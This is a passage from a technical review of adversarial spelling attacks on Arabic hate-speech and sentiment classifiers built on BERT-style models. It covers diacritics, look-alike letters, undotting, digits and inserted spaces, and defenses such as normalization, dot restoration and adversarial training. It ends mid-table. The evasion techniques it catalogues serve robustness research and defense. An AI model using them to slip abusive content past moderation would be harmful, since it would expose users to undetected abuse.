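Alshahrani and Aksoy trained one model to decide whether each tweet is offensive and whether it is hate speech. The model combines MARBERT version 2 with a BiGRU, a network that reads the sequence in both directions. Their main data source was OSACT2020, a public set of labeled Arabic tweets. They added more hateful examples to the training data but kept the original class balance in the test set, so the result is more realistic than one from a balanced test set.

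Their program found the word whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. It then altered the tweet in one of five ways, used in rotation: substituting a character, inserting spaces, deleting a character, swapping neighboring letters, or translating the whole tweet into English and back. The scores are macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels.

| Task | Original tweets | Altered tweets |
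|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 88% | 74% |
| Offensive language | 93% | 87% |

The average may understate the problem for hate speech, the rarer class. If F1 for non-hateful tweets stayed at 98%, F1 for hateful ones would have fallen from 78% to 50%. Adversarial training and automatic repair of the input recovered about half the loss in both tasks.

Each attack affected about a fifth of the tweets, so equally damaging attacks would each account for about 20% of the errors. Back-translation accounted for 43% of the errors on hate speech, and inserted spaces for 24%. On offensive language, inserted spaces (26%) and deleted characters (23%) accounted for the most errors. Much of the 14-point drop for hate speech therefore came from back-translation, which may soften the abuse when it rewords a tweet.

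The substitution attack can replace a letter with a look-alike, a neighboring key, a digit, or a letter with a mark such as the sukun in place of its dots. Alshahrani and Aksoy do not report separate results for these changes, so their test cannot show how much harm a diacritic or a changed letter dot does on its own.

Substitutions can also change a text's correct label. Alshahrani and Aksoy give the example of المفسدة ("corrupting"), which becomes المفيدة ("useful") when one letter is wrong. A detector that does not flag the new sentence is correct, because the substitution has removed the insult.

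### Digits for letters

Digits are normal in Arabizi spelling, where they represent consonants that the Latin alphabet lacks. A harmless comment in Abdellaoui and colleagues' data reads *twe7echt sou7abi bzaf*, "I miss my friends so much", with 7 for ح (*ḥ*). A detector that treats digits inside words as a sign that the words have been disguised would wrongly flag such comments.

People on Iraqi social media also put digits inside Arabic-script words, sometimes to get past moderation and sometimes just to write informally. For example, مرحبا (*marḥabā*, "hello") becomes مر7با. Reading this requires knowing the convention, which anyone used to Arabizi does.

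A few digits stand for the same Arabic letter across regions, such as 3 for ع and 7 for ح, while others vary. The digit 9 usually stands for ص (*ṣ*) in Iraqi posts. Moroccans use it for ق (*q*), as in *9aleb*, "search", and Alshahrani and Aksoy's attack uses it for و (*w*). A test has to follow the habits of the detector's users, or it will contain spellings they cannot read.

Common cleaning steps can further distort words spelled with digits. Alshahrani and Aksoy's ordinary preprocessing removes numbers, which would reduce مر7با to مربا, the word for "jam". In Latin script, one of Abdellaoui and colleagues' deletion attacks removed the 5 from *linti5abat* ("the elections"), along with digits in two other words, and the detector no longer flagged the comment. These digits represent consonants in Arabizi, so the attack removed more of the text than the number of deleted characters suggests.

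In *Offensive Language Detection in Arabizi*, Bensalem, Mout and Rosso found that BERT-like models could identify offensive Arabizi with high accuracy, although differences between dialects and between sources of text still caused difficulty. This result applies to Arabizi as people usually spell it, not to words disguised with inserted digits.

### Multilingual HateCheck

Röttger and colleagues built Multilingual HateCheck to find specific weaknesses that an overall score does not show. Native speakers with experience in hate-speech research wrote its short statements in ten languages. Each statement tests one ability, such as recognizing a threat or distinguishing abuse from a quotation of abuse. Most statements come from templates that repeat the same sentence with different protected groups.

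The Arabic part is in Egyptian Arabic and has about 3,570 statements in 27 tests. At least two of three reviewers disagreed with the writers' label on 7% of the statements. The writers attributed most of the disagreements across the ten languages to reviewers not following the guidelines, and kept all the statements.

Five of the Arabic tests concern spelling. Röttger and colleagues ran them on a version of XLM-T they had fine-tuned on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, without any labeled Arabic.

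| Spelling test | Correctly flagged as hateful |
|---|---|
| Accepted alternative spellings | 85.6% |
| Latin character replacement | 83.0% |
| Repeated characters | 82.9% |
| Spaces between letters | 65.8% |
| Arabizi | 60.9% |

In the published example of an alternative spelling, the word for "cages" is spelled with a glottal stop instead of *q*, as many Egyptians pronounce it. The name "Latin character replacement" is less clear, because its example contains no Latin letter. In that example, خالص (*khāliṣ*, "completely") is spelled كالص, with *k* instead of *kh*.

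The first three scores compare well with the model's results for normally spelled hate, which ranged from 75% to 95% depending on the type. But every statement in the spelling tests is hateful, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. This model flagged far too much Arabic as hateful, including 52% of positive statements about protected groups and about 90% of statements that denounced hate. Its score of 83% on disguised abuse may therefore be due more to this over-flagging than to any ability to recognize altered spellings.

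The Arabic tests leave out vowel diacritics, tatweels and undotted text, and they have no non-hateful statements with unusual spelling. A tester can fill the second gap by respelling the suite's non-hateful statements and counting how many more of them the detector flags. The tester can then respell the hateful statements in the same way and count how many the detector no longer flags. The suite cannot replace a test on real posts, as its makers point out, because it covers only one dialect and a limited set of groups.

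### Perturbations without a separate test

The Moroccan studies, Alshahrani and Aksoy's detector, and Multilingual HateCheck cover typing errors and inserted spaces much better than changes specific to Arabic script.

| Change | Evidence on hate speech or offensive language |
|---|---|
| Vowel diacritics | only as part of Alshahrani and Aksoy's substitution attack |
| Tatweel | none |
| Persian and Urdu look-alikes, presentation forms | none |
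| Changed letter dots | no separate score; part of the same substitution attack |
| Undotting a whole text | none |
| Spelling by sound or dialect | one test in Multilingual HateCheck, hateful statements only |
| Repeated letters | both Moroccan studies and Multilingual HateCheck |
| Digits for letters in Arabic script | only as part of the same substitution attack |

*Evading Detection or Triggering False Alarms?* also attacked content-moderation models by changing letter dots, but it describes the effect only in general terms. There is also no separate result for the everyday variants of alef and ta marbuta, which Alshahrani and Aksoy's preprocessing merges before the text reaches the model.

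Results from sentiment analysis can partly substitute for tests of detectors, because a detector built on AraBERT or CAMeLBERT has the same tokenizer and vocabulary gaps as a sentiment classifier built on that model. The effect on the label may differ, however. Rom and Bar's sentiment model could still use the words that remained readable without their dots, whereas a detector may have no other evidence once the one offensive word is unreadable.

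Undotting is the most urgent missing test because people already use it to evade filters. A tester could undot both the offensive and the harmless comments in an existing dataset, then report recall and the share of harmless comments flagged. If the detector gave every undotted comment the same label, it would either miss all the abuse or flag everyone who writes without dots.

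## Normalizing spelling before classification

Orthographic normalization undoes many of these changes before classification by applying fixed rules to every text that don't depend on its meaning. Deleting a tatweel always restores the word, and a Persian kaf in an Arabic post almost always stands for an Arabic one. Researchers use such rules mainly because ordinary Arabic text contains many variant spellings. *CAMeL Tools* (Obeid, Zalmout and colleagues, 2020) cites a count in which 32% of the words in online MSA comments had spelling errors.

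### What normalization guarantees

Call the normalization procedure N and the classifier F, so that the whole system gives a text *x* the label F(N(x)). If an altered text *x′* and the original normalize to the same string, the system must give them the same label:

if N(x′) = N(x), then F(N(x′)) = F(N(x))

This follows because F receives the same input both times. The result holds for any classifier, however badly trained, that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model that samples its answers at random does not meet this condition.

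The guarantee is only that the label stays the same, so if the classifier mislabels the original, it also mislabels every altered version that normalizes to the same string. Normalization can also make an error unavoidable. Deleting diacritics makes the Arabic for "How beautiful the sky is!" identical to the Arabic for "What is the most beautiful thing in the sky?", so the classifier must get one of the two labels wrong, even if the writer marked the vowels.

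### A procedure in five steps

1. Apply Unicode's NFKC normalization. It converts presentation forms (in the ranges U+FB50–U+FDFF and U+FE70–U+FEFF) to normal letters. It also joins a letter and a separate combining hamza (U+0654) into a single character, such as ؤ (U+0624).
2. Map look-alike letters to Arabic ones: ک (U+06A9) and ڪ (U+06AA) to ك (U+0643), ی (U+06CC) to ي (U+064A), and ہ (U+06C1) and ە (U+06D5) to ه (U+0647).
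3. Delete the tatweel (U+0640), zero-width characters such as U+200C, and the diacritics (U+064B–U+0652 and U+0670).
4. Merge the letters that writers often interchange: أ, إ, آ and ٱ (U+0623, U+0625, U+0622 and U+0671) become ا (U+0627), ى (U+0649) becomes ي (U+064A), and ة (U+0629) becomes ه (U+0647).
5. Shorten any run of three or more identical letters to two.

The deletions and mergers are standard. *alkhder at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), a paper on translation into Arabic dialects, gives nearly the same list of code points, and *SHAMS* describes the letter mergers as the default in most Arabic language processing. The look-alike step is less common, but Basis Technology's *Appendix B. Arabic, Persian, and Urdu Token Analysis* documents several of its mappings.

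### Reasons for the order

NFKC goes first because the later rules list only ordinary code points. For example, NFKC converts the presentation forms of the Persian kaf to U+06A9, which the look-alike step can then map to the Arabic letter.

NFKC needs two small workarounds. It puts a space before stand-alone diacritics such as U+FE70, so the program should delete the ranges U+FE70–U+FE7F and U+FC5E–U+FC63 first. It also cannot join a combining hamza to a Persian ya. After the look-alike step replaces the Persian ya with an Arabic one, a second NFKC pass will combine the pair into ئ (U+0626). Basis Technology's software has a separate rule for this case.

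Tatweels and diacritics must be removed before applying any rule that depends on neighboring letters. In جميـيـيل, a tatweel separates each *y* from the next, so a rule for repeated letters finds none. *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator* (2026) gives the same reason for removing Qur'anic marks early. Letter forms must also be merged before repeated letters are capped, because a writer can mix forms of alef in one run, as in راأاائع for رائع ("wonderful"). Deletion and merging can happen in either order, since each merging rule applies to one character at a time.

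Most mistakes in the deletion step come from choosing the wrong Unicode range. *Linking Hadith Narrator Identities Across Heterogeneous Arabic Biographical Databases* (2026) warns that U+0610–U+064A, which a programmer might take for a list of diacritics, contains every Arabic consonant. The Qur'anic validator deletes U+06D6–U+06FC, which is harmless for its purpose but would remove Persian digits (U+06F0–U+06F9) from a tweet. Deleting only the nine everyday diacritics is also not enough if an attacker uses rarer ones. It is safer to delete every character in the Arabic blocks that Unicode classes as a nonspacing mark. If the text has already been normalized with NFKC, this keeps the hamza in أ and ؤ, because it is part of the letter.

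### Hamza on waw and ya

Published procedures differ in how they handle ؤ and ئ. Obeid and colleagues turn both into the stand-alone hamza, ء. *alkhder at AlexandriaX-2026* removes the hamza and keeps the letter under it, so they become و and ي. *SHAMS* leaves them unchanged. *Arab Voices* (2026), a study of speech recognition, also turns them into و and ي, but does so by applying NFKD, which splits letters from their combining marks, and then deleting all the marks.

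How a normalizer handles ؤ and ئ matters for مسؤول and مسئول, the two current spellings of "official". Removing the hamza turns them into مسوول and مسيول, which are still different. Replacing each letter with a stand-alone hamza turns both into مسءول, so the classifier gives them the same output. But people rarely write مسءول, so a pretrained model's vocabulary is unlikely to contain it, and the tokenizer would probably split it into fragments. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model may do better to leave ؤ and ئ unchanged and accept that an attacker can swap them.

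### The AraBERT preprocessor and CAMeL Tools

AUB MIND Lab's *AraBERTv2 / AraGPT2 / AraELECTRA* documents the preprocessor as one function with default settings. CAMeL Tools, a Python toolkit from New York University Abu Dhabi, offers separate functions, and none runs unless the user calls it. A paper that reports cleaning its text "with CAMeL Tools" therefore also needs to name the functions it used.

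| Step | AraBERT preprocessor, default settings | CAMeL Tools |
|---|---|---|
| NFKC | no option for it | a function, with NFC as an alternative |
| Look-alike letters | no mapping | the *arclean* map |
| Tatweel | deletes it | among its utilities |
| Diacritics | deletes eight, but not the dagger alif | a function, which includes the dagger alif |
| Alef, ya and ta marbuta | leaves them unchanged | one function for each |
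| Repeated letters | shortens runs of three or more to two | not among its listed utilities |

CAMeL Tools provides the letter functions in *camel_tools.utils.normalize* and the look-alike map in *camel_tools.utils.charmap*. The map also deletes every character outside Arabic, ASCII and Latin-1, including emojis. The AraBERT preprocessor also removes emojis by default. In sentiment analysis, removing emojis can discard the clearest sign of how the writer felt. CAMeL Tools lets users supply their own map, so a developer can keep emojis and add missing look-alikes.

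For AraBERT versions 0.2 and 2, the preprocessor replaces any character outside its accepted list with a space. The list does not include the Persian kaf, so کتاب ("book") becomes تاب ("he repented"). A word written in presentation forms disappears. The dagger alif also becomes a space, which splits هٰذا ("this") in two. Applying NFKC and the look-alike map first, and deleting the dagger alif, would prevent all three problems without producing any spelling that AraBERT did not see in training.

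### One sentence through every step

The sentence قرأت كتابا ممتعا جدا في المكتبة means "I read a very enjoyable book in the library". The altered version below drops a hamza, uses a Persian kaf, adds a vowel mark and a tatweel to "enjoyable", and stretches "very" with extra alefs. It also uses presentation forms and an undotted final ya for "in", and ends "library" with a ha.

| Stage | Sentence |
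|---|---|
| Altered | قرات کتابا مُمتـعا جدااا ﻓﻰ المكتبه |
| After NFKC | قرات کتابا مُمتـعا جدااا فى المكتبه |
| After mapping look-alikes | قرات كتابا مُمتـعا جدااا فى المكتبه |
| After deleting tatweel and diacritics | قرات كتابا ممتعا جدااا فى المكتبه |
| After merging letters | قرات كتابا ممتعا جدااا في المكتبه |
| After capping repeated letters | قرات كتابا ممتعا جداا في المكتبه |
| Original after all five steps | قرات كتابا ممتعا جدا في المكتبه |

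The last two rows differ by one alef in the word for "very", so the guarantee does not cover this sentence. It would have if the attacker had not changed that word. If the attacker had instead written ممثعا for ممتعا, with one dot too many, the wrong letter would have passed through every step unchanged.

Deletion restores the altered text's ordinary spelling, but merging mostly changes the original text to match the altered one. The altered sentence already had قرات and المكتبه, and merging gave the original the same spellings. Every clean text therefore reaches the classifier in a slightly nonstandard spelling, which causes most of the drawbacks of normalization.

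### Which changes the steps undo

| Change | Example | Step that acts on it | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added diacritics, right or wrong | كِتَاب | deletion | fully |
| Tatweel | كتـاب | deletion | fully |
| Presentation forms | ﺟﺒﻞ | NFKC | fully |
| Persian or Urdu look-alike | کتاب | look-alike map | fully, if the map lists the letter |
| Hamza dropped from alef or added to it | اخبار | merging | fully |
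| Final ya without dots | فى | merging | fully |
| Ta marbuta written as ha | مدرسه | merging | fully |
| Hamza on a different carrier | مسئول | optional merging | only if both become ء |
| Repeated letters | جميييل | cap | partly |
| Whole text undotted | حٮر | merging | partly (final ya only) |
| Letter dots changed | كباب for كتاب | none | not at all |
| Plain and emphatic consonants swapped | سيف for صيف | none | not at all |
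| Sound-based dialect spelling | هادا for هذا | none | not at all |
| Full stops or spaces between letters | ك.ت.ا.ب | none | not at all |
| Digits for letters | مر7با | none | not at all |

Capping repeated letters at two only partly undoes repetition, because it gives all the stretched versions of a word the same spelling but doesn't restore the original. The versions of جميل ("beautiful") with three, four or ten *y*s all become جمييل. A cap of one would restore جميل, but it would also turn ممتع ("enjoyable") into متع. Even a cap of two damages a few correct words, such as تتتابع ("they follow one another", said of events), which has three *t*s.

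### Why dot swaps and dialect spellings escape

A rule that merges two letters applies to every text. Merging ى with ي loses little information because many writers already interchange them and readers expect it. Nobody interchanges ب and ت, and the difference separates words such as كباب ("kebab") and كتاب ("book"). Turning كباب back into كتاب requires knowing that the writer meant "book", which a fixed table of characters cannot determine. Such a table can make the two spellings match only by merging ب and ت everywhere, for example by removing the dots from all text.

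Dialect spelling raises the same difficulty, and the changes are less regular. Restoring هذا from هادا requires deleting an alef and changing د to ذ, but the same letter change would misspell دار ("house"). Obeid and colleagues list مبيقولهاش, مبيقلهاش and مبؤلهاش among the recorded spellings of the Egyptian word for "he does not say it". These are still three different strings after all five normalization steps, because they differ in their written vowels and consonants.

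Some of the variation in dialect text involves alef, ya and ta marbuta, which the merging step handles. *alkhder at AlexandriaX-2026* scored machine translations into 13 national varieties of Arabic from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference translation. Normalizing both the translation and the reference raised the average score by 1.56 points from 20.80, with gains of 0.64 for Moroccan and 2.68 for Saudi Arabic. Most of the remaining mismatch comes from word choice rather than spelling, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much variation the rules remove.

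### Merged words and lost emphasis

Deleting the shadda from مدرّسة (*mudarrisa*, "female teacher") leaves مدرسة, which most people would read as *madrasa*, "school". Merging the alefs turns سأل ("he asked") into سال ("it flowed"). The rest of the sentence usually shows which word the writer meant, and sentiment seldom depends on the difference. But merging removes evidence that helps identify dialects.

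The procedure also discards most of the emphasis that tatweels and repeated letters can add. A developer could count the deleted characters and give the classifier the count as an extra input. But two texts with the same normalized form N(x) could then get different labels, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Mismatch with the training text

If a classifier was trained on ordinary spelling, merging letters makes its input differ from its training data. The merging step makes two of the changes that Alshahrani and Alshahrani used as attacks, one to ta marbuta and one to alef. Each changed about 6% to 8% of the labels from two CAMeLBERT sentiment classifiers. Not every new label was wrong, but a developer who adds the merging step without retraining should expect a similar share of labels to change, even on clean text.

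*What the Query Remembers* found a similar pattern in classical poetry search. Removing diacritics and tatweels greatly improved all three models. Merging alef, ya and ta marbuta and deleting non-Arabic characters then made the right verse less likely to appear in the first five results, by 8.9, 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points. However, the right verse came first more often after this step for one model (31.8% against 25.6%) and less often for another.

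*AraToken* reports that its normalization rules reduced the number of tokens per word from 1.311 to 1.199, but that language modeling was worse with the alefs merged. After further training on Arabic, the language model Qwen3-0.6B had a prediction error of 3.03 with the alefs merged and 2.43 with them kept apart. The paper concludes that the position of the hamza carries useful information. Two other explanations are possible. The error is an average per token, and the two versions split text into different tokens, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Qwen3 was also originally trained on ordinary spelling, which could have put the version with merged alefs at a disadvantage. The study did not test any task such as classification.

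Training on text normalized in the same way removes part of the mismatch. But fine-tuning cannot change the vocabulary, so a word like اغنيه (for أغنية, "song") may still split into more pieces than the standard spelling.

Mismatch can also arise because a dataset is cleaner than the posts a classifier will receive. Ibrahimi and Mourhir released their Moroccan comments with diacritics, punctuation and repeated letters already removed. A detector trained on these comments needs the same cleaning in use, or its input will contain characters that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Nobody can measure how much the cleaning hurts classification on this dataset, because the original spellings are gone.

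### The case against stripping diacritics

Gorman and Pinter accept the first step of the procedure but object to part of the third. They argue that consistent Unicode normalization has almost no downside. On a Hindi parsing task, NFKC alone raised accuracy from 87.09 to 87.38. Normalization also helps with Arabic text that keeps its diacritics. They found the shadda and vowel of عدّة (*ʿidda*, "number") in one order in one well-known corpus and in the opposite order in another. Unicode's standard order puts the vowel first, the reverse of correct spelling, so a program has to pick one order and use it throughout.

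Gorman and Pinter oppose stripping diacritics in most cases because it discards information that readers use. In Greek, the accent distinguishes the word for "law" from the word for "district", yet the developers of GreekBERT removed all accents from its training text. Gorman and Pinter suggest this as a reason for the model's poor performance at analyzing word forms. They also argue that models handle diacritics badly because developers removed them from the training text, which then leads developers to strip them from the input as well.

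Inoue and colleagues found that sparse natural diacritics did not hurt the nine language models they tested, so they conclude that stripping diacritics "may not be necessary". They caution that their evidence is mostly in Modern Standard Arabic and does not cover fine-tuned models.

### Diacritics that an attacker chooses

These findings concern diacritics that writers add to help the reader, but an attacker can put diacritics on every word and choose wrong ones. Full diacritic marking lowered accuracy even for Inoue and colleagues' language models, and the attack by Alajmi and colleagues reduced AraBERT's accuracy almost to zero. Wrong diacritics contain no information worth keeping, and a program cannot easily tell them from correct ones.

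Stripping diacritics only from heavily marked texts would not protect a model like AraBERT, because a single diacritic on an important word is probably enough to make that word unknown to the model. An attacker could therefore stay below any threshold for stripping.

Gorman and Pinter found that mBERT split a fully marked verse of the Qur'an into 47 tokens, against 12 without diacritics. This is an argument for including marked text when training a new model, but people using mBERT as it stands could reduce the token count by stripping the diacritics. Gorman and Pinter acknowledge that users cannot change the decisions of those who trained the model, and that stripping may be sensible where writers use diacritics inconsistently.

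Even after stripping, mBERT turned three words of the verse into unknown tokens. Exactly three words in the verse begin with ٱ (U+0671), a form of alef that is common in Qur'anic text but rare elsewhere. This letter is the likely cause, and the merging step would replace it with a plain alef.

Whether to strip diacritics depends on the kind of text and how the model was trained. Social-media posts contain few diacritics, so stripping them removes very little information from a sentiment or hate-speech classifier's input and prevents an easy attack. A classifier for children's books or poetry would lose much more information, so its developer has a good reason to train a model that can use diacritics.

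### Testing the defense

Attacking the classifier alone is a poor test of the system people use. The attack program should send its texts through normalization and the classifier together, and rank words by the resulting probabilities. Diacritics will then have no effect, so a program that searches for damaging changes will move on to other changes. If the tester instead generates the altered texts using only the classifier and normalizes them afterwards, the defense will look stronger than it is, because the attack was not adapted to it.

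The guarantee also allows a check that does not involve the model. For each altered text, the tester compares N(x′) with N(x). If the two strings match for a share *c* of the texts that the system labeled correctly at first, the attack has failed on all of those, so

attack success rate ≤ 1 − c

If *c* is below 100% for an attack that only adds diacritics or tatweels, the procedure has a bug, such as a missing code point. Another quick test is to run the procedure again on its own output. If the text changes, one of the rules ran too early.

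Measuring accuracy on clean text before and after each normalization step shows how much accuracy the defense loses there. In the poetry search, a single comparison before and after all the steps would have shown only a large gain and hidden the loss from merging. For the merging step, the tester should also retrain the classifier on merged text. Otherwise, the result combines the effect of lost information with the effect of training on unmerged text and testing on merged text.

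Counting the texts that normalization makes identical despite their different labels gives the number of errors it forces. This number should be close to zero in most sentiment datasets. *Does a Modern-Handwriting Warm-Up Help Historical Arabic OCR?* (2026), a study of text recognition, reports every score with and without normalization, because merging alef and hamza forms alone lowered its error rate by several points. Robustness tests could do the same.

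### How far published attack results would survive

No published attack on Arabic classifiers seems to have targeted a system with all five steps in place. The outcome against such a system follows from the guarantee for some of these attacks and has to be inferred for the rest.

Alajmi and colleagues' diacritic attack is the clearest case for normalization. Deleting the added diacritics restores each tweet exactly, so AraBERT's accuracy must return from 2% to about 94%, its accuracy on the clean versions of the same tweets. Adversarial training, the defense they tried, raised it only to 22.6%. The diacritics must be deleted before Farasa splits the words. MARBERT's accuracy should also return, from 94% to 99%. If it did so only when deletion came before splitting, Farasa would explain why MARBERT lost any accuracy at all.

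Normalization would probably do little to weaken their look-alike attack, because the procedure has no rule for letters that differ only in their dots, apart from ya and alif maqsura. AraBERT scored 0% against this attack, so an attacker who found that diacritics no longer worked could change dots instead and do just as well. Normalization would probably also do little against Alshemali and Kalita's one-letter attack, except where it swaps alefs that differ only in their hamza.

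The effect of normalization on the phonetic attack is harder to judge because the attack mixed different kinds of changes. In the printed example, ألصديق هوا ("the friend is"), merging alef forms removes the false hamza from the first word but leaves the extra alef on the second. Laatyaoui and Saber changed book reviews by swapping plain and emphatic consonants or adding an alef to the end of a word. Nearly all of these changes would remain after normalization, but their success rates were low even without it, at 3% to 6.5%.

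CAMeLBERT would still fail on undotted text, because none of the rules cover the archaic letter shapes. The rules would also leave in the full stops between letters, which let text evade the Moroccan detector. A rule that deletes punctuation inside words would remove them, but the AraBERT preprocessor instead puts spaces around punctuation, so ك.ت.ا.ب becomes four separate letters with full stops between them.

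## Restoring dots and training on perturbed text

Fixed rules cannot turn كباب ("kebab") back into كتاب ("book"), because the right word depends on the rest of the sentence. A developer can instead edit the model's vocabulary so that it accepts undotted words, train a second model to restore the dots, or train the classifier on altered text. The first two methods only help with dots, but training on altered text can in principle cover any change.

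### Three repairs for undotted text

Rom and Bar tried two edits to CAMeLBERT's vocabulary and one model that restores dots. None requires further training of CAMeLBERT or the classifiers built on it.

The first edit removes the dots from all 30,000 vocabulary entries. Each entry pairs a string with a number that selects a vector. Without dots, كتاب ("book") and كباب ("kebab") both become كٮاٮ, and the tokenizer can give that string only one number. If both words were entries, they would now share one word's vector, and the other word's vector would go unused. Rom and Bar counted 5,852 entries, about a fifth, that became identical this way.

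Rom and Bar suspected that a smaller vocabulary would hurt the model, so their second edit keeps the dotted entries and adds undotted spellings with the same numbers. Both كتاب and كٮاٮ then map to the vector for "book". An undotted spelling is added only if the vocabulary does not already contain it, which produced 17,280 additions but leaves some words ambiguous. The undotted form of شعر ("poetry") is سعر ("price"), already a common word, so undotted "poetry" still gets the vector for "price". Ordinary dotted text should be almost unaffected, though they do not report a score for it.

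The third repair, AReDotter, is a model that translates undotted Arabic into ordinary Arabic. Rom and Bar built it by fine-tuning an existing Arabic-to-English translation model on 10 million tweets, each paired with an automatically undotted copy. AReDotter rewrites a post before CAMeLBERT receives it.

The table shows F1 on fully undotted text and, in parentheses, how much of the loss from undotting each repair recovered.

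| Repair | Sentiment | Named entities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.86 | 9.16 |
| Undotted vocabulary | 64.50 (76%) | 72.85 (88%) |
| Extended vocabulary | 65.03 (79%) | 71.68 (87%) |
| AReDotter | 68.27 (91%) | 67.97 (81%) |

Rom and Bar consider the difference between the two vocabularies insignificant. Both score lower than dotted text (70.55 and 81.39), partly because words spelled the same without dots must share a vector. The scores may also be lower because some letters have two undotted shapes. The entry من can be the whole word *min* ("from") or the start of منزل (*manzil*, "house"), and removing the dot from its second letter leaves a different shape in each case. An entry with only one of these shapes would not match the other, and Rom and Bar do not explain how the program handled such entries.

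### Why restoration can invent words

AReDotter generates each token based on the input and the tokens it has already generated. It isn't constrained to keep the input's letter shapes or number of words, so it could replace an unfamiliar name with a more common word or add a word that fits the sentence but wasn't in the input.

Rom and Bar believe that entity recognition is more sensitive to such mistakes than sentiment analysis, which would explain why AReDotter did worst on entity recognition and best on sentiment analysis. Replacing an island's name with another word seldom changes whether a tweet is positive, but it removes the name that the recognizer has to find.

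They suggest a tagging model as a remedy. A tagger assigns one letter to each shape in the undotted text, so it cannot add or drop anything. If the developer restricts the choices to letters with the same shape, ح can become only ح, ج or خ. The tagger can still choose the wrong dots and produce a different word or a non-word.

### Later work on restoring dots

Alhathloul and Ahmad (2022) built restoration models of this kind in *Automatic dottization of Arabic text (Rasms) using deep recurrent neural networks* and mention moderating undotted posts as one use. Their best model worked letter by letter and got 2.0% to 5.5% of characters wrong on four datasets. Some of the choices are hard even for people. For example, the Arabic words for "he writes", "she writes" and "we write" (يكتب, تكتب and نكتب) share one undotted form, although confusing them would rarely matter to a sentiment classifier.

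Alomari and colleagues trained a letter tagger on Arabic Wikipedia in 2026. It got 1.25% of letters and 5.1% of words wrong. If word errors were independent, about 35% of 20-word posts would have no errors (0.949^20).

A much simpler method would be a table that replaces each undotted word with its most common dotted form. On the text it was built from, the table's error rate cannot exceed half the uncertainty, in bits per word, that remains after the dots are removed. For Wikipedia that uncertainty is 0.24 bits, so the table would get at most 12% of words wrong. Developers should try the table first to see how much a neural model adds. Both methods would probably do worse on dialect tweets, where spelling varies more and many words never appear in Wikipedia.

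A large language model can also restore dots. *A Tale of Two Scripts* (2025) tested GPT-4o on Judeo-Arabic, which is Arabic written in Hebrew letters. Some of these letters stand for two Arabic consonants, and a dot shows which one the writer meant. A program converted the text to Arabic script letter by letter, and GPT-4o then corrected the result.

| Words | Accuracy with dots in the source | Accuracy without dots |
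|---|---|---|
| All | 90.4% | 86.4% |
| Words without dotted letters (83.4%) | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| Words with dotted letters (16.6%) | 93.4% | 72.1% |

The overall loss is only four points, mainly because few words had dots to lose. Among words that had lost several dots, GPT-4o got only 31.5% right. Ordinary Arabic has many more such words, so the overall figure understates the likely loss on undotted posts. The comparison is loose, however, because the ambiguous letters differ and current models are much stronger than GPT-4o.

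No later study seems to have measured how well a classifier works on text with restored dots, so Rom and Bar's scores remain the best evidence.

### Text with only some dots changed

Rom and Bar removed every dot from their test texts. An attacker may remove only a few, or swap one dotted letter for another, and the repairs handle such text differently. The table applies when both vocabularies have an entry for "book".

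| Input | Undotted vocabulary | Extended vocabulary | Undotted vocabulary, input undotted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| كتاب, all dots | unknown | "book" | shared entry |
| كٮاب, one letter undotted | unknown | fragments | shared entry |
| كٮاٮ, no dots | shared entry | "book" | shared entry |
| كباب, dots swapped | unknown | "kebab" | shared entry |

The undotted vocabulary on its own fails even on ordinary text, because it contains no dotted letters. The extended vocabulary has the fully dotted and fully undotted spellings of each entry but none in between. A word with four dotted letters, such as تنتشر ("it spreads"), has 16 possible spellings, because each of those letters can keep or lose its dots, and the extended vocabulary covers two of them. The tokenizer should split the other 14 into fragments instead of treating them as unknown, since the vocabulary also has undotted single letters.

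AReDotter learned only from fully undotted tweets, so its behavior on partly dotted text is hard to predict.

Removing all remaining dots from the input before processing it solves the problem for both AReDotter and the undotted vocabulary. Every version of the word then becomes كٮاٮ, including the one with swapped dots. Undotting thus acts as another normalization rule with the same guarantee: two texts that differ only in their dots get the same label. The guarantee does not cover changes to a letter's basic shape, such as replacing ب with ن at the end of a word. The program must also recognize other dotless characters that apps may use, such as an alif maqsura in the middle of a word.

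This guarantee requires accepting lower scores on clean text. Undotting an ordinary tweet produces the same text that Rom and Bar tested, so their scores apply to clean and altered tweets alike. Sentiment F1 would be 68.27 with AReDotter, 2.3 points below the score on ordinary text without any defense. With the undotted vocabulary, it would be 6.1 points below.

If F1 behaved like a simple average, sending every post through AReDotter would raise the overall score only when more than about 9% of posts were undotted (2.28/25.69). Most platforms would do better to undot and restore only posts that contain an archaic shape such as ٮ, which ordinary Arabic text almost never has. An attacker could avoid this check by swapping ordinary letters, so a platform that expects targeted attacks may prefer to undot and restore every post.

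Another option is to train the classifier on undotted text. The small sentiment models that Alomari and colleagues trained did about as well without dots as with them, even when Farasa split the words first (77.0% without dots, 77.6% with them). Their whole-word language model was also 26% smaller without dots and trained 23% faster per pass through the data. Nobody appears to have tried this with a pretrained model like CAMeLBERT. Fine-tuning it with the undotted vocabulary might recover some of the six points, because the shared vectors could adjust to their new meanings.

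### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training adds perturbed texts with their correct labels to the training data. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the classifier on ordinary labeled text.
2. Attack the training texts, never the test texts, to produce altered copies.
3. Discard copies whose correct label has changed, and give the others the label of the original.
4. Fine-tune the classifier again on the originals and the copies together.
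5. Attack the test texts using the retrained classifier, and measure accuracy on both the clean and the altered versions.

The fourth step minimizes a sum with two penalties for each text, one for the original *x* and one for its altered copy *x′*:

loss = Σ [ −log p(y | x) − log p(y | x′) ]

Here *y* is the correct label and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to it. The sum is lowest when the model assigns the correct label a high probability for both versions.

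The fifth step matters because the new classifier may correctly label altered texts made for the old one, even if a fresh search would quickly find others that it mislabels.

Retraining does not change the vocabulary, so no number of examples can teach the model which word an unknown token replaced. It can only learn to rely more on the remaining words. A model that splits the altered word into fragments has a better chance of learning to recognize it, because the fragments still contain information about the word.

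### Five sentiment classifiers after adversarial training

Alajmi and colleagues applied adversarial training to all five of their sentiment classifiers. The table shows accuracy under attack after this training, with the gain in percentage points in parentheses.

| Model | Diacritics | Look-alike letters | Phonetic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 22.6% (+20.6) | 20.9% (+20.9) | 92.9% (+1.9) |
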